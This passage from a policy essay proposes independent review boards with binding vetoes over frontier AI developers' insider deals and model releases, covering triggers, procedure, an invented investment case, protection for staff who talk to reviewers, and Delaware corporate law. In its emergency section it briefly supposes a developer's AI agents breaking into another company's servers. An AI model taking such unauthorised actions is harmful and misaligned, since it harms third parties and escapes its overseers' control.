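Delay is a drawback of these boards, particularly for a company whose competitors have none. Caputo concedes that independent safety teams would slow decisions down and that money spent on safety cannot go towards delivering the benefits of AI. He accepts these drawbacks as part of regulation because a developer's profit motive can diverge from the public good. Yoshino and Lemos argue that private boards can respond faster than legislators. That may be right, but a board could still be too slow for an executive who wants to release a model within days. How much a delay matters depends on the decision. A few weeks of review would hardly have mattered for OpenAI's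 right to buy power from Helion, which runs to 2035.

A veto may also blur responsibility. If the board approves a release that goes wrong, the directors can blame the board's approval, and the board can blame the information it received. Schuett and colleagues also worry that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly because they expect the board to catch mistakes. They think clear expectations and suitable incentives could reduce this effect. The charter could also provide that the board's approval never excuses the directors, who would still have to reach their own decision first. Even then, people may still be careless if they know someone else will check their work.

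The last objection, which has some basis, is that a respectable board could help companies avoid legislation. OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued for self-regulation when they opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, and according to Caputo the governor vetoed it partly because of such claims. Yoshino and Lemos reply that legislation is necessary but too slow to be sufficient, since companies will have moved on to new technology by the time lawmakers have dealt with the old. Caputo also expects external regulation to remain necessary, even if developers adopt his plan. The defenders of these bodies therefore do not offer them as a replacement for law, but a company lobbying against a bill could present them as one. A board with real power would at least give the public something in return, while a purely advisory board could serve the same lobbying purpose without constraining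 the company.

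## Which decisions go to the board and how a review runs

A review board learns of a decision only if the company reports it, so the charter has to specify what the company must report and when. U.S. federal securities law already requires listed companies to disclose insider deals, and the New York Stock Exchange requires a company's independent directors to review them beforehand. These rules are good models for personal conflicts but help little with institutional ones.

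### The register and the trigger

The procedure starts with a register of interests, set up before anyone proposes a deal. Directors and senior officers list what they and their close relatives own, owe and control, including family funds, loans, board seats and promised future stakes. They update it within days of any change, and the review board has its own copy. A register of shareholdings alone would have missed Zilis's tie to Musk and Altman's seat on the board of Merge Labs. The register should also record favours that insiders ask of the company's investors and suppliers, such as Altman's request that SoftBank back Helion. Mondaq's *Related Party Disclosures* suggests that companies may want staff to report every related-party transaction internally, whatever the amount. This is sensible because insiders would otherwise decide for themselves which transactions are too small to report.

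The trigger determines which of these interests leads to a review. The simplest kind is a money threshold, and the best-known example is Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K. As the rule stood in June 2026, a company must describe any transaction over $120,000 in which a related person has a direct or indirect material interest, if it took place since the start of the company's last financial year or is currently proposed (eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*). Related persons include directors, nominees for director, executive officers and shareholders with 5 per cent or more (Carpenter Wellington's *What Public Companies Should Know About Related Party Transactions Disclosure*). For smaller companies the threshold is 1 per cent of average total assets if that is less than $120,000. The SEC reads the rule broadly and has brought cases over missing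 disclosures, including one against Lyft (Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024)).

Item 404 requires disclosure, which a company can make after it has signed the deal. Under NYSE rules, the audit committee or another independent body of the board of directors has had to review related-party transactions in advance since April 2021 and prohibit any it finds inconsistent with the interests of the company and its shareholders (BCLP's *NYSE Revises Related Party Transaction Approval Rule*). The requirement at first covered deals of any size, but the exchange restored the $120,000 threshold in August 2021 (BCLP's *NYSE Further Revises Definition of Related Party Transaction* (2021)).

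A threshold is easy to apply, but $120,000 is far too low for a full outside review at a company with more than a trillion dollars in commitments. The board would spend its time on minor matters, such as the salaries of executives' relatives. Raising the figure doesn't solve the problem, because a very large deal may involve little private gain, as with Altman's small stake in Cerebras. The threshold should therefore consider both what the insider could gain and what the company would spend.

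Another approach is to list the decisions that require review, such as buying a company in which an officer has invested, merging with a business that has the same controlling owner, or weakening a published safety policy. Nobody has to admit to a conflict for the review to start. But lists go out of date, and lawyers can design a transaction that isn't on the list.

A general test of material conflict would cover those transactions. It could apply to any decision in which a reasonable outsider would expect private or commercial gain to affect the company's judgement. The weakness is that somebody has to apply the test, and a company that applies it to itself may decide that no review is needed, as Altman did with GPT-4 Turbo. It would be better to make thresholds and named decisions automatic and let the board itself use the general test to call in anything else it hears about. A trigger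 for personal conflicts might then read:

> The company must notify the review board of any transaction under discussion from which a director, a senior officer, a holder of 5 per cent of its shares, or a close relative of any of them could gain more than $120,000. If the transaction is worth more than $10 million, or the person could gain more than $1 million, the company must not agree to it until the review board has approved it. Transactions with the same person or business within 24 months count as one.

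The two higher figures are a starting point, and a developer should adjust them once it knows how many cases they produce. The 5 per cent threshold comes from Item 404. It would miss some suppliers that have invested in the developer, such as Nvidia at OpenAI, so the list of named decisions should include large contracts with any such supplier.

### A trigger for institutional conflicts

Personal conflicts leave records of who owns shares, and an accountant can estimate how much a deal would add to the shares' value. Institutional conflicts have no equivalent, because the gain goes to the company that the decision-makers are supposed to serve. If a developer releases a model three weeks before it sells shares, the release may raise the share price, but the developer may also have finished its tests on schedule and have no reason to wait. A trigger that covered any decision in which revenue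 might compete with safety would cover nearly everything the company does, because every commercial release brings in money. The NYSE's standard doesn't help either, since a rushed release may benefit shareholders.

The trigger should therefore depend on facts that an outsider can check, without requiring anyone to prove a motive:

> The company shall obtain the review board's approval before it releases a model more capable than any it has already released, or gives such a model wider access to the company's systems, if (a) it expects to sell shares or close a funding round within 90 days; (b) it has shortened, skipped or changed a safety test that its policy required when training began; or (c) a member of its safety staff has objected in writing.

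Each part has problems. Under part (a), a developer that raises money every few months would almost always be within 90 days of a share sale, so it would be simpler to send every major release to the board. The company could also claim it had no firm plan to sell, so the charter should treat hiring a bank or opening talks with investors as a plan. Part (b) would be useless if the company could relax its policy just before training, which is why weakening the policy belongs on the list of named decisions. Part (c) gives managers a reason to discourage written objections.

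The board can judge the release by comparing it with the schedule and tests the company had set before it planned the share sale. If the company has since dropped a test, it should have to give a technical reason that would apply even without a sale.

### From notice to ruling

The company should notify the review board when serious discussion of a deal begins, before anyone negotiates a price. A one-page notice is enough if it states who the parties are, who stands to gain and roughly how much, and who is handling the matter. The conflicted person withdraws that day from the whole process, including the choice of staff. If that person is the chief executive, an independent director should take charge, because every other officer reports to the chief executive.

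The company then sends the board a file, which should contain the draft contract, the business case, the alternatives considered, an independent valuation, earlier dealings with the same party, and the names of everyone who worked on the proposal, along with any objections they raised. A senior officer certifies that the file is complete. Genuine competitive bids can replace part of the valuation. Item 404 exempts deals priced by competitive bidding, but SEC staff don't allow the exemption if the company picks a connected supplier that wasn't the lowest bidder (PwC's *Section 230. Item 404*).

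The board can question anyone involved, and it hires its own valuers, engineers or lawyers with a budget that the company cannot cut during a case. For an investment or a large contract, a reasonable deadline would be 30 days after the board receives a complete file, with one extension of 15 days. A model release needs a shorter deadline, and the board should follow the tests as they happen so that it doesn't start from nothing on the last day.

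The board may approve the proposal, approve it with conditions, delay it or refuse it. If it delays, it should specify what evidence is missing and when it will decide, because otherwise the delay amounts to an unexplained refusal. The board must give written reasons for every ruling, including those of any dissenting members, and publish a version for the public.

The company should publish the procedure as well. Item 404(b) requires listed companies to describe their policy for reviewing deals with insiders, and the description may cover the types of transaction, the standards, who applies them and whether the policy is in writing, according to Mondaq's *Disclosing Related Party Transactions Under the New Executive Compensation Regulations*. Companies must do this even if they have no such deals to report (PwC's *Section 130 Item 404*). OpenAI has never released the details of its conflict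 policy, but it would have to describe at least the main features if it listed on the stock market.

Finally, someone outside the company has to check that it met the conditions, so each condition needs a date and a test that an accountant or engineer can apply. Long-running deals need repeated checks. GableGotwals' *NYSE Approves Amendments to Related Party Transaction Requirements* (2021) notes that the NYSE reminds companies to re-evaluate transactions that continue from year to year.

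### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer plans to invest $500 million in a power company in which its chief executive owns 10 per cent. The funding round values the power company at $30 billion before the new money, up from $5 billion. The chief executive's shares rise on paper from $500 million to $3 billion, a gain of $2.5 billion. If the developer is the only new investor, it gets about 1.6 per cent of the power company and his stake falls to about 9.8 per cent, but his shares are still worth $3 billion.

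On day 1 the chief executive tells the company's top lawyer that he wants to propose the investment. His stake is in the register and the deal exceeds both higher thresholds, so the lawyer notifies the review board that afternoon. The chief executive withdraws, and the director who chairs the audit committee takes over. On day 3 the review board's nine members check their own holdings. One has money in a competing power company and leaves the case.

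The file arrives on day 8. It contains no comments from the developer's engineers, and the power company paid for the only valuation. The board's secretary rejects the file as incomplete. By day 15 the developer has added the staff's names, their messages about the deal, and two alternatives they had considered. The 30 days start then, so the deadline is day 45.

The board hires a valuer and a power engineer, and between days 18 and 26 its members interview six employees without their managers present. Two of the employees say they doubted the power company's construction schedule but kept quiet because they knew whose idea the investment was. On day 30 the valuer values the power company at $9 billion to $12 billion before new investment. Most of the gap between that and $30 billion comes from an assumption that the developer will sign a long-term electricity contract, which nobody has negotiated,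 so the developer would be paying extra for shares because of its own future purchases.

On day 33 the chief executive answers questions and then leaves. He argues that a shortage of electricity would cost the developer far more than a high share price, and that no other supplier has offered as much power. The board's engineer thinks he is right about the shortage and too hopeful about the schedule. On day 38 the company sees a draft ruling and can correct factual errors or point out secrets. The board votes seven to one on day 41 to approve the investment on four conditions:

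- The price may not value the power company at more than $12 billion before new money.
- The developer pays $100 million now and $400 million at the same price once an independent engineer confirms that the first plant is delivering electricity.
- The chief executive may not sell his shares or borrow against them before the second payment.
- Any electricity contract between the two companies comes back to the board.

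At the lower price, the full $500 million would buy 4 per cent of the power company, and the chief executive's paper gain would fall to $700 million. The dissenting member thinks this is still too large a private interest. The power company could reject the terms. Because a price ceiling makes the board partly a negotiator, some boards would prefer to require that an unconnected investor set the price. The developer's own directors must still approve the investment, and they do so on day 44. Three months later, an outside accountant checks the price paid and confirms that the chief executive still holds his shares and has not borrowed against them.

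### Missed deadlines, emergencies and split deals

The charter has to specify whether the board's silence at the deadline counts as approval or refusal. Treating it as approval lets business continue, but rewards the company for answering questions slowly and the board for avoiding difficult cases. If silence counts as refusal, the board can block a deal without giving reasons. Refusal is still the better default for insider deals, because the company can usually buy or invest elsewhere and the insider can wait. The board should have to explain publicly why it missed the deadline, and repeated misses should be grounds for removing members.

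Refusal should also be the default for a major release, though it is more costly there because a competitor may gain customers while the board does nothing. Routine updates and security fixes should not require board review, because a busy board could delay the fix for a known fault.

In an emergency, the company must be free to do anything that reduces danger, such as shutting down a model or cutting off its internet access. A developer whose agents are breaking into another company's servers cannot wait for a meeting. It should tell the board within a day, and the board should then review the action. The exception shouldn't cover steps that increase risk or spend money on an insider's business. If an executive says a funding round closes on Friday, the company can sign a contract that takes effect only if the board approves. If the seller refuses to wait, two or three board members could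 hear the case within 48 hours and either reject the deal or allow only steps that the company can reverse.

A company could avoid a $10 million trigger by splitting a $90 million deal into ten purchases of $9 million each, so the sample trigger adds up transactions over 24 months. The parts may also look different from one another, as when a company first invests in a supplier and later signs a contract that raises the supplier's value. In a related example from SEC staff, described in Cooley's *New SEC interps regarding Reg S-K, Item 404*, a company signs a large lease with an unconnected landlord, who pays an insider a commission of less than $120,000 for negotiating it. Because the commission depends on the value of the lease, the staff treat the insider as having an interest in the lease itself, and the company must report both the lease and the commission if that interest is material.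 The staff also count all of an employee's compensation, not just salary, as Posner explains in *New interps under Item 404, related-person transactions*. A review board should likewise count options, guarantees and promised later payments.

### Trade secrets and staff who talk to reviewers

A company has good reason to fear leaks, and a board that received every secret would be an attractive target for thieves. Reviewing an insider deal rarely requires technical secrets. For a model release, the board may need test results and an account of how the safeguards work, which members could read on the company's premises without taking copies. The charter should list the few things the company may withhold. If the company withholds anything else, the board should assume the missing document would have hurt the company's case, because otherwise the company would gain by hiding it. Redactions should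 apply only to the reasons the board publishes.

Protecting the people who provide information is harder. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Both deny sharing confidential information. OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's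 email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier.

The dismissals followed a leak investigation, which a Wall Street Journal report described (Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). In September a news site had published claims about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI suspected the three had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, and its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. But METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the news site.

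OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the three described in their public letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what the violations were.

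Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company investigating a leak would reasonably worry about disappearing messages on an app it hadn't approved, and it may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. The three say they never received a written explanation. Korbak and Balesni also say former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with OpenAI, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid it.

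Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. It didn't, and in November it named METR as one of four assessors. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's terms still limit what Apollo Research can publish from conversations with staff, although Apollo can disclose when OpenAI has refused to confirm an employee's account. The limit protects OpenAI from rumours but gives it some control over which staff accounts reach the public.

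Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a letter in which the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Anthropic has partly adopted such a rule by telling employees to share information with METR, except in listed categories.

A review board's charter should include a similar list and let any employee contact the board's staff through a channel the company does not run. It should also require the company to show the board its evidence before finalizing the dismissal of anyone who has spoken to the board in the past year. The company could still suspend that person and cut off access to its systems immediately. The board would have ten working days to decide only whether contact with reviewers was one of the reasons for the dismissal. Some employees might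 contact the board just to gain this protection, and the company would have to pay them for another two weeks. But a company with a sound case would also benefit, because it could prove that case to outsiders in confidence. The board should keep its informants' names from the company, although in a small team a manager may be able to guess who talked.

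## How a board's decision can be made legally binding

A review board's refusal binds a company only if somebody can go to court when the company ignores it. Whether anyone can sue depends mainly on the law of the state where the company is incorporated. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts directors in charge of running a company, so a veto held by outsiders has to be carefully structured to be legally binding.

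### The directors' power to manage

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company's business, or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate is the founding document that a company files with the state. Lawyers often call it the charter, but it is separate from a review board's charter.

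Companies often sign contracts that limit their freedom. A loan agreement, for example, may forbid further borrowing without giving the bank control of the company. A contract that lets outsiders block mergers, investments and product releases goes further, and a shareholder can argue that the directors have given away a power that the law assigned to them. The leading Delaware case on this argument concerned a veto held by a company's founder.

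### Moelis and section 122(18)

In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his consent before the directors took various actions. In 2023 a Florida firefighters' pension fund that held shares in the bank sued. In February 2024 a judge of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, struck down much of the agreement because it took away a large part of the directors' authority and was not in the bank's certificate of incorporation. The judge added that the bank could have issued a "golden share" with rights to vote and appoint directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Validity of “New Wave” Stockholder Agreement Terms* (2024). The terms of such a share are part of the certificate, so section 141(a) would not have been an obstacle.

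Other companies had similar agreements, and their lawyers protested. Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024. As it now stands, the section lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder, by contract, that it will not take certain actions, or will not take them without the approval of "1 or more persons or bodies". These may include directors and shareholders but are not limited to them, so a review board seems to qualify. The contract cannot contradict the certificate or contain anything that would be unlawful in one. The directors decide what the company should receive in return, and the section does not require a shareholder vote.

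Hiatt (2025) argues that the section advances Delaware's commitment to letting companies and investors arrange control by contract. A critique on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) objects that it overturns the model of the corporation as a perpetual entity. Directors can now bind their successors for decades. This helps a founder who wants to keep control after selling most of his shares, and would equally help directors who want an outside veto to last after they leave.

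On 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling, without deciding whether section 141(a) had allowed the founder's vetoes. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains that the court held the vetoes were at most voidable, not void, because the bank could lawfully have put them in its certificate. A voidable act stands unless someone challenges it in time, and the company can repair the defect, whereas a void act can never be made valid. The pension fund had three years to sue but took nine, so its claim failed under the doctrine of laches, which bars claims brought after unreasonable delay.

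Law firms disagree about whether the 2024 amendment applies to older agreements. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, write that it was not retroactive, while Gibson Dunn writes that it authorised earlier agreements too, except in lawsuits already finished or pending. This disagreement would not affect a review board created now.

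In May 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court applied its reasoning to three more consent rights in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*. The court distinguished facial challenges from as-applied challenges. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff claims that a clause can never operate validly, and the time limit runs from the day the company signs the agreement. An as-applied challenge concerns how someone used the clause on a particular occasion, so it can come much later. Wagner, the shareholder who sued, lost because her facial challenge was late and she had not alleged that anyone had exercised the rights.

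A review board could operate for years without being sued, then face its first lawsuit when it first refuses approval. In an as-applied challenge, the court looks at who did what, when and how, so the board's written reasons, its requests for documents and the deadlines it kept would all become evidence.

In response to the lawsuit, BRP agreed with the main holder of the consent rights that it could act without consent if its independent directors decided, unanimously and in good faith, that the action was in the best interest of the company and its shareholders. If a developer's contract with a review board had such a clause, the developer's independent directors could override the review board. This would be most dangerous in an institutional conflict, because independent directors are a weak safeguard there.

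### Vetoes that a company can create itself

The certificate of incorporation is the safest place for the review board's veto. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code allows the certificate to give directors' powers to other people, and section 102 allows a provision to depend on facts outside the document, which can include a decision by a named body. A certificate could state, for example, that the company may not invest in a business partly owned by one of its officers until the review board approves the investment.

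The essential rules have to be set out in full in the certificate of incorporation itself: what triggers a review, how members are chosen and what happens if a deadline is missed. In the 2024 case *Seavitt v. N-able*, the Court of Chancery struck down parts of a certificate that were "subject to" a separate agreement with the company's two largest investors (Stark, 2024, *Corporate Charters May Not Incorporate Substantive Provisions of Other Agreements by Reference*). A line making the company's powers subject to the review board's charter could fail for the same reason. Rules in the certificate are harder to correct, so minor matters such as meeting dates should stay out.

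A shareholder can ask a court to stop a breach of the certificate, but the review board probably can't unless it holds a share. If the company signs a contract without the review board's approval, the contract is probably voidable under Moelis, because the company could have signed it lawfully with that approval. Sections 204 and 205 let a company ratify some defective acts, so the certificate should require the review board's approval for ratification too.

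If the limit in the certificate counts as a limit on the company's powers, section 124 also protects the other party to the contract. The contract stays valid unless a court sets it aside, which the court can do if all the parties to the contract are part of the case and the result would be fair. The court may then award the other party compensation for its losses, but not for the profits it expected to make.

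Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the directors propose an amendment to the certificate, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. The certificate can require a larger majority, and shareholders then need that same majority to remove the requirement. But founders who hold most of the votes may still be able to abolish the review board, even if the threshold is high.

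A special share makes the veto much harder to abolish. The company creates a class of one share, with almost no financial value, and gives it to a trust or foundation. An amendment that harms the special rights of a class needs that class's approval, so the company cannot remove the veto unless the holder agrees. The company could try to avoid this by merging into a new company with a different certificate, or by moving to another state. The terms of the share should require the holder's consent to any merger, conversion or move that would weaken its rights.

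The share can carry consent rights or election rights. With consent rights, the company may not take a listed decision until the holder agrees, which is binding pre-action review. With election rights, the holder chooses some of the directors. The certificate can give those directors extra votes, and only the holder can remove them without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses election rights. Election rights give the holder influence over every decision the directors make, including ones that no trigger covers, but the elected directors owe loyalty to the company and may vote against the holder's wishes.

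The holder of the veto share has to be a person or organisation that will last. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties. A purpose trust pursues an aim, such as the safe development of AI, and has no beneficiaries who could sue, so its founding document should name an enforcer with the right to take the trustees to court. If the trust or foundation is charitable, the state attorney general can usually do this. The trustees could serve as the review board, or the document could require them to use the share as a separate review board decides. The document should also forbid the trustees to sell the veto and prevent the company from amending or dissolving the trust. Otherwise, the company could remove the veto without amending its own certificate.

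A company that does not want to change its certificate can contract with the trust or foundation under section 122(18). The trust or foundation must own a share or be about to acquire one, and must sign as a shareholder. The section would not protect a contract with an outside body that has no shares and no prospect of acquiring any, and a shareholder could challenge such a contract under section 141(a).

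A contract is weaker than a certificate in that a breach does not by itself invalidate the company's action. The other party may have a remedy for the breach, as Insights (2024), a corporate law journal, explains, but damages would be small because a trust that pursues AI safety loses no money when a developer overpays for shares in a power company. The contract should therefore state that the trust may seek an injunction, which forbids an act, or specific performance, which compels the company to keep its promise. It should also give the review board the right to sue in its own name. The parties can cancel the contract whenever they both wish, so the trustees' independence matters even more than with a special share.

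A committee of directors is the easiest body to set up and to dissolve. Under section 141(c), only directors may sit on it, although it can hire outside advisers. It can exercise nearly all the powers of the full board, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that must by statute go to shareholders. If only a resolution created the committee, the full board can take the decision back by passing another. A provision in the certificate, or a section 122(18) contract, can protect the committee by requiring its approval. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of directors.

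### Undertakings, regulators' orders and statutes

The remaining routes involve a public authority, which the founders cannot outvote. A developer that needs an attorney general's consent, for instance because a charity is giving up assets, may promise in return to keep a review board and obey it. The attorney general can then enforce the promise. If a court has made the agreement an order, disobeying it is contempt of court, which can lead to fines. Without such an order, the attorney general may first have to prove a breach. The review board and the public usually cannot enforce the promise unless its terms allow them to.

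Attorneys general also leave office, and a successor may have other priorities or agree to relax the terms. The settlement should therefore require the company to tell the attorney general about each of the board's refusals and to publish any request to change the terms. OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California are the main existing example of an agreement with attorneys general.

A regulator with the statutory power to do so can impose the same duty by order, without the company's agreement. It can usually seek penalties as well as compliance, and may be able to inspect the company to see whether it obeyed. The company can challenge the order in court, and a later head of the agency may withdraw it.

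A statute could do the most to make a board's decisions binding. Legislators could require every frontier AI developer to have a review board, let the board go to court, and void any insider deal the board had not approved. A statute would also answer the objection that a careful developer loses time to its competitors, because the competitors would have to wait too. But the legislature could later repeal it, and courts could strike it down or find that federal law overrides it. California's governor vetoed even the much less intrusive SB 1047, so developers who want a binding board soon will probably have to create one themselves.

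The table compares the routes. For those that a company can create itself, it assumes a Delaware corporation.

| Route | Who can enforce it | What a court can order | Whether an unapproved act is void | Who can repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision in the certificate | Shareholders | An injunction; setting aside a contract | Probably voidable | Directors and a majority of votes, or more if the certificate says so |
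| Special share with consent rights | The holder, and other shareholders | The same | Probably voidable | The same, plus the holder of the share |
| Contract with a trust or foundation | The trust or foundation, and anyone the contract names | An injunction, specific performance or damages | No, it is a breach of contract | The parties together |
| Committee of directors | Directors and shareholders, if the certificate protects the committee | Little, if the committee rests on a resolution | No, if the full board can decide instead | The full board, unless the certificate or a contract prevents it |
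| Undertaking to an attorney general | The attorney general | Compliance; fines for contempt if the terms are a court order | Usually not, unless the terms or a court provide for it | The attorney general and the company, with the court's approval where there is an order |
| Regulator's order | The regulator | Compliance and penalties | Depends on the regulator's statute | The regulator, or a court on appeal |
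| Statute | Whoever the statute names | Whatever the statute provides | If the statute says so | The legislature |

A developer acting on its own would do best with a special share that carries consent rights, held by a purpose trust. A contract could also cover the review board's funding and access to documents, since those subjects need too much detail for a certificate. The board of directors could still set up a safety committee to prepare cases for the review board.

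A court can set aside an investment and order the return of the money, but it cannot undo the effects of a model that millions of people have used for a month. The only remedy that fully works for a release is an injunction beforehand. The certificate or contract should therefore require the company to give ten working days' public notice before releasing a model without approval, even if it believes it has the right to do so. This would give the review board or trust time to ask a judge for an injunction.

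### Approval that protects a conflicted deal

If a director or officer has a personal interest in a deal, shareholders can ask a court to undo it or to make that person pay. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law lists approvals that prevent such claims. Legislators rewrote it in March 2025, and a deal with a director or officer, or with a business in which one has a stake, is now protected if it meets any one of three conditions:

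- The directors, or a committee of them, know the material facts, and a majority of the disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.
- Disinterested shareholders approve it by a majority of the votes they cast, with full information and without coercion.
- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

If most of the directors have an interest in the deal, the first condition requires a committee of at least two directors who do not. For a deal with a controlling shareholder, the committee must also have the power to negotiate the deal and reject it. If a controlling shareholder is buying out the other investors, the deal needs approval from both the committee and the disinterested shareholders, unless the deal is fair.

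Under section 144, OpenAI's disinterested directors could have protected the $500 million Helion investment by approving it in good faith, provided they knew about Altman's stake and his role in the talks. The section expressly covers deals that the interested person initiated or negotiated, and even deals on which an interested director voted. Altman's narrow recusal therefore exceeded what the section requires, and a developer that wants to exclude the conflicted person from the whole process has to write its own rule.

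The test for being disinterested is also fairly easy to meet. At a listed company, a director who meets the stock exchange's independence rules is presumed disinterested unless he or she is a party to the deal. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. Being nominated by an interested person is not enough by itself. A family relationship can be enough, so a tie like the one between Zilis and Musk might disqualify a director from approving a deal with him, if shareholders found out.

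In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, decided on 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a Clearway Energy shareholder's argument that the 2025 rewrite violated Delaware's constitution. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the new protections do not unlawfully take away the Court of Chancery's power to grant equitable remedies, and that the legislature could apply them to claims that arose before the change. The court was answering constitutional questions, so the ruling gives little guidance on how informed or independent a committee has to be.

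A review board's approval meets neither of the first two conditions, because its members are neither directors nor voting shareholders. Even a unanimous ruling would leave a deal open to legal challenge if the disinterested directors had not also approved it. The ruling would still be evidence that the deal was fair, particularly if the review board had commissioned its own valuation. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert's report, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. It is sensible for the review board to rule first, so that the disinterested directors have its report when they vote.

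If the certificate requires the company to consult the review board, the directors' approval does not cure a failure to do so either. Section 144(d)(6) preserves everyone's right to seek an injunction or similar relief when a company has not followed its certificate or bylaws, or has violated "any plan, agreement, or order of any governmental authority" that binds it. This clearly covers an attorney general's settlement. It is less clear whether "agreement" includes a private contract with a trust, but the trust could still sue the company for breach.

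Section 144 is almost useless for institutional conflicts. Its definition of a material interest excludes benefits that go to the company or its shareholders generally, so a director who approves a rushed release because it will raise the share price for all shareholders is disinterested under the statute. A review board needs its own test for those decisions. The chapter on public benefit corporations is the only part of Delaware's corporation law that comes close to providing one.

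### What public benefit corporation law adds

Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' returns with other interests, including the purpose named in its certificate of incorporation. A developer whose certificate names the safe development of AI may therefore give up profit for safety. Shareholders would then find it harder to argue that the directors had no right to accept a review board's veto that reduced profits.

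The duty to balance is a much weaker constraint. A director's informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A director with a large shareholding could therefore vote for an early release, record that the directors had considered the risks, and probably avoid liability.

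Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At the price of OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, a 2 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $17 billion. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent, so a listing would let many more investors sue. Customers, employees and members of the public cannot bring this claim even if a model harms them badly, though they may have other claims. A trust with one special share couldn't bring it alone either, but it could enforce the rights attached to the share.

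The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The certificate can require these reports to be more frequent, public and certified by a third party. A developer could have its review board certify them, which would give the board a regular occasion to say whether commercial pressure had changed safety decisions. But shareholders can give up public benefit status by amending the certificate, normally with a simple majority, so the special share's consent rights should cover that amendment too.

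### The members' duties and legal protection

The members' duties depend on how the board gets its power. Under section 141(a), a certificate that transfers directors' powers to other people also transfers the directors' duties, so members of the outside board who exercise such powers may owe the company the same loyalty and care as directors do. Delaware law treats close corporations, which have few shareholders, similarly. Under section 350 of the Delaware Code, *Agreements restricting discretion of directors*, shareholders who take over the directors' powers also take over the liability.

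If members of the review board owe a duty of loyalty to the company, they could have the same institutional conflict the board is meant to avoid. They are less likely to owe this duty if they have only the right to give or withhold consent, and if the certificate or contract states what they must consider. Trustees of a purpose trust owe their duties to its purpose. The documents should still require members to act honestly, disclose their own interests and keep confidential information secret, and should let someone sue them if they take a bribe.

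Section 144 treats anyone with the right to elect a majority of the directors as a controlling shareholder, so a trust with that right can be liable for disloyalty, bad faith or taking an improper personal benefit. A trust that has only a veto, and less than a third of the votes, falls outside the definition. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025), in *Contract Rights and Control*, argue that the legislators who narrowed the concept of control in 2025 overlooked the effect of section 122(18) contracts. This gap lets members of a review board block a deal without taking on a controller's duties, but it does the same for a founder with a contractual veto, who may have a private interest in using it.

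Members also need protection from the cost of lawsuits. A founder who loses a $2.5 billion gain because of the board's ruling has a strong reason to sue, and few part-time members could pay for their own defence. Section 145 lets a company indemnify its directors, officers, employees and agents, which means paying their legal costs and any damages. It also covers people who serve another organisation, such as a trust, at the company's request. The person must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the action was in, or not opposed to, the company's best interests. A member who blocked a profitable release to protect the public may struggle to meet that test.

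The statute gives outsiders less protection than directors. A company must pay the legal costs of a director who successfully defends a case, but it can choose whether to pay an agent's. If the company sues a member, section 145 allows it to cover the member's expenses but not the damages. The company can set its own terms for advancing an agent's legal fees, and it might retaliate for a refusal by delaying the money until the member gave up. It could also argue that an independent reviewer was never its agent.

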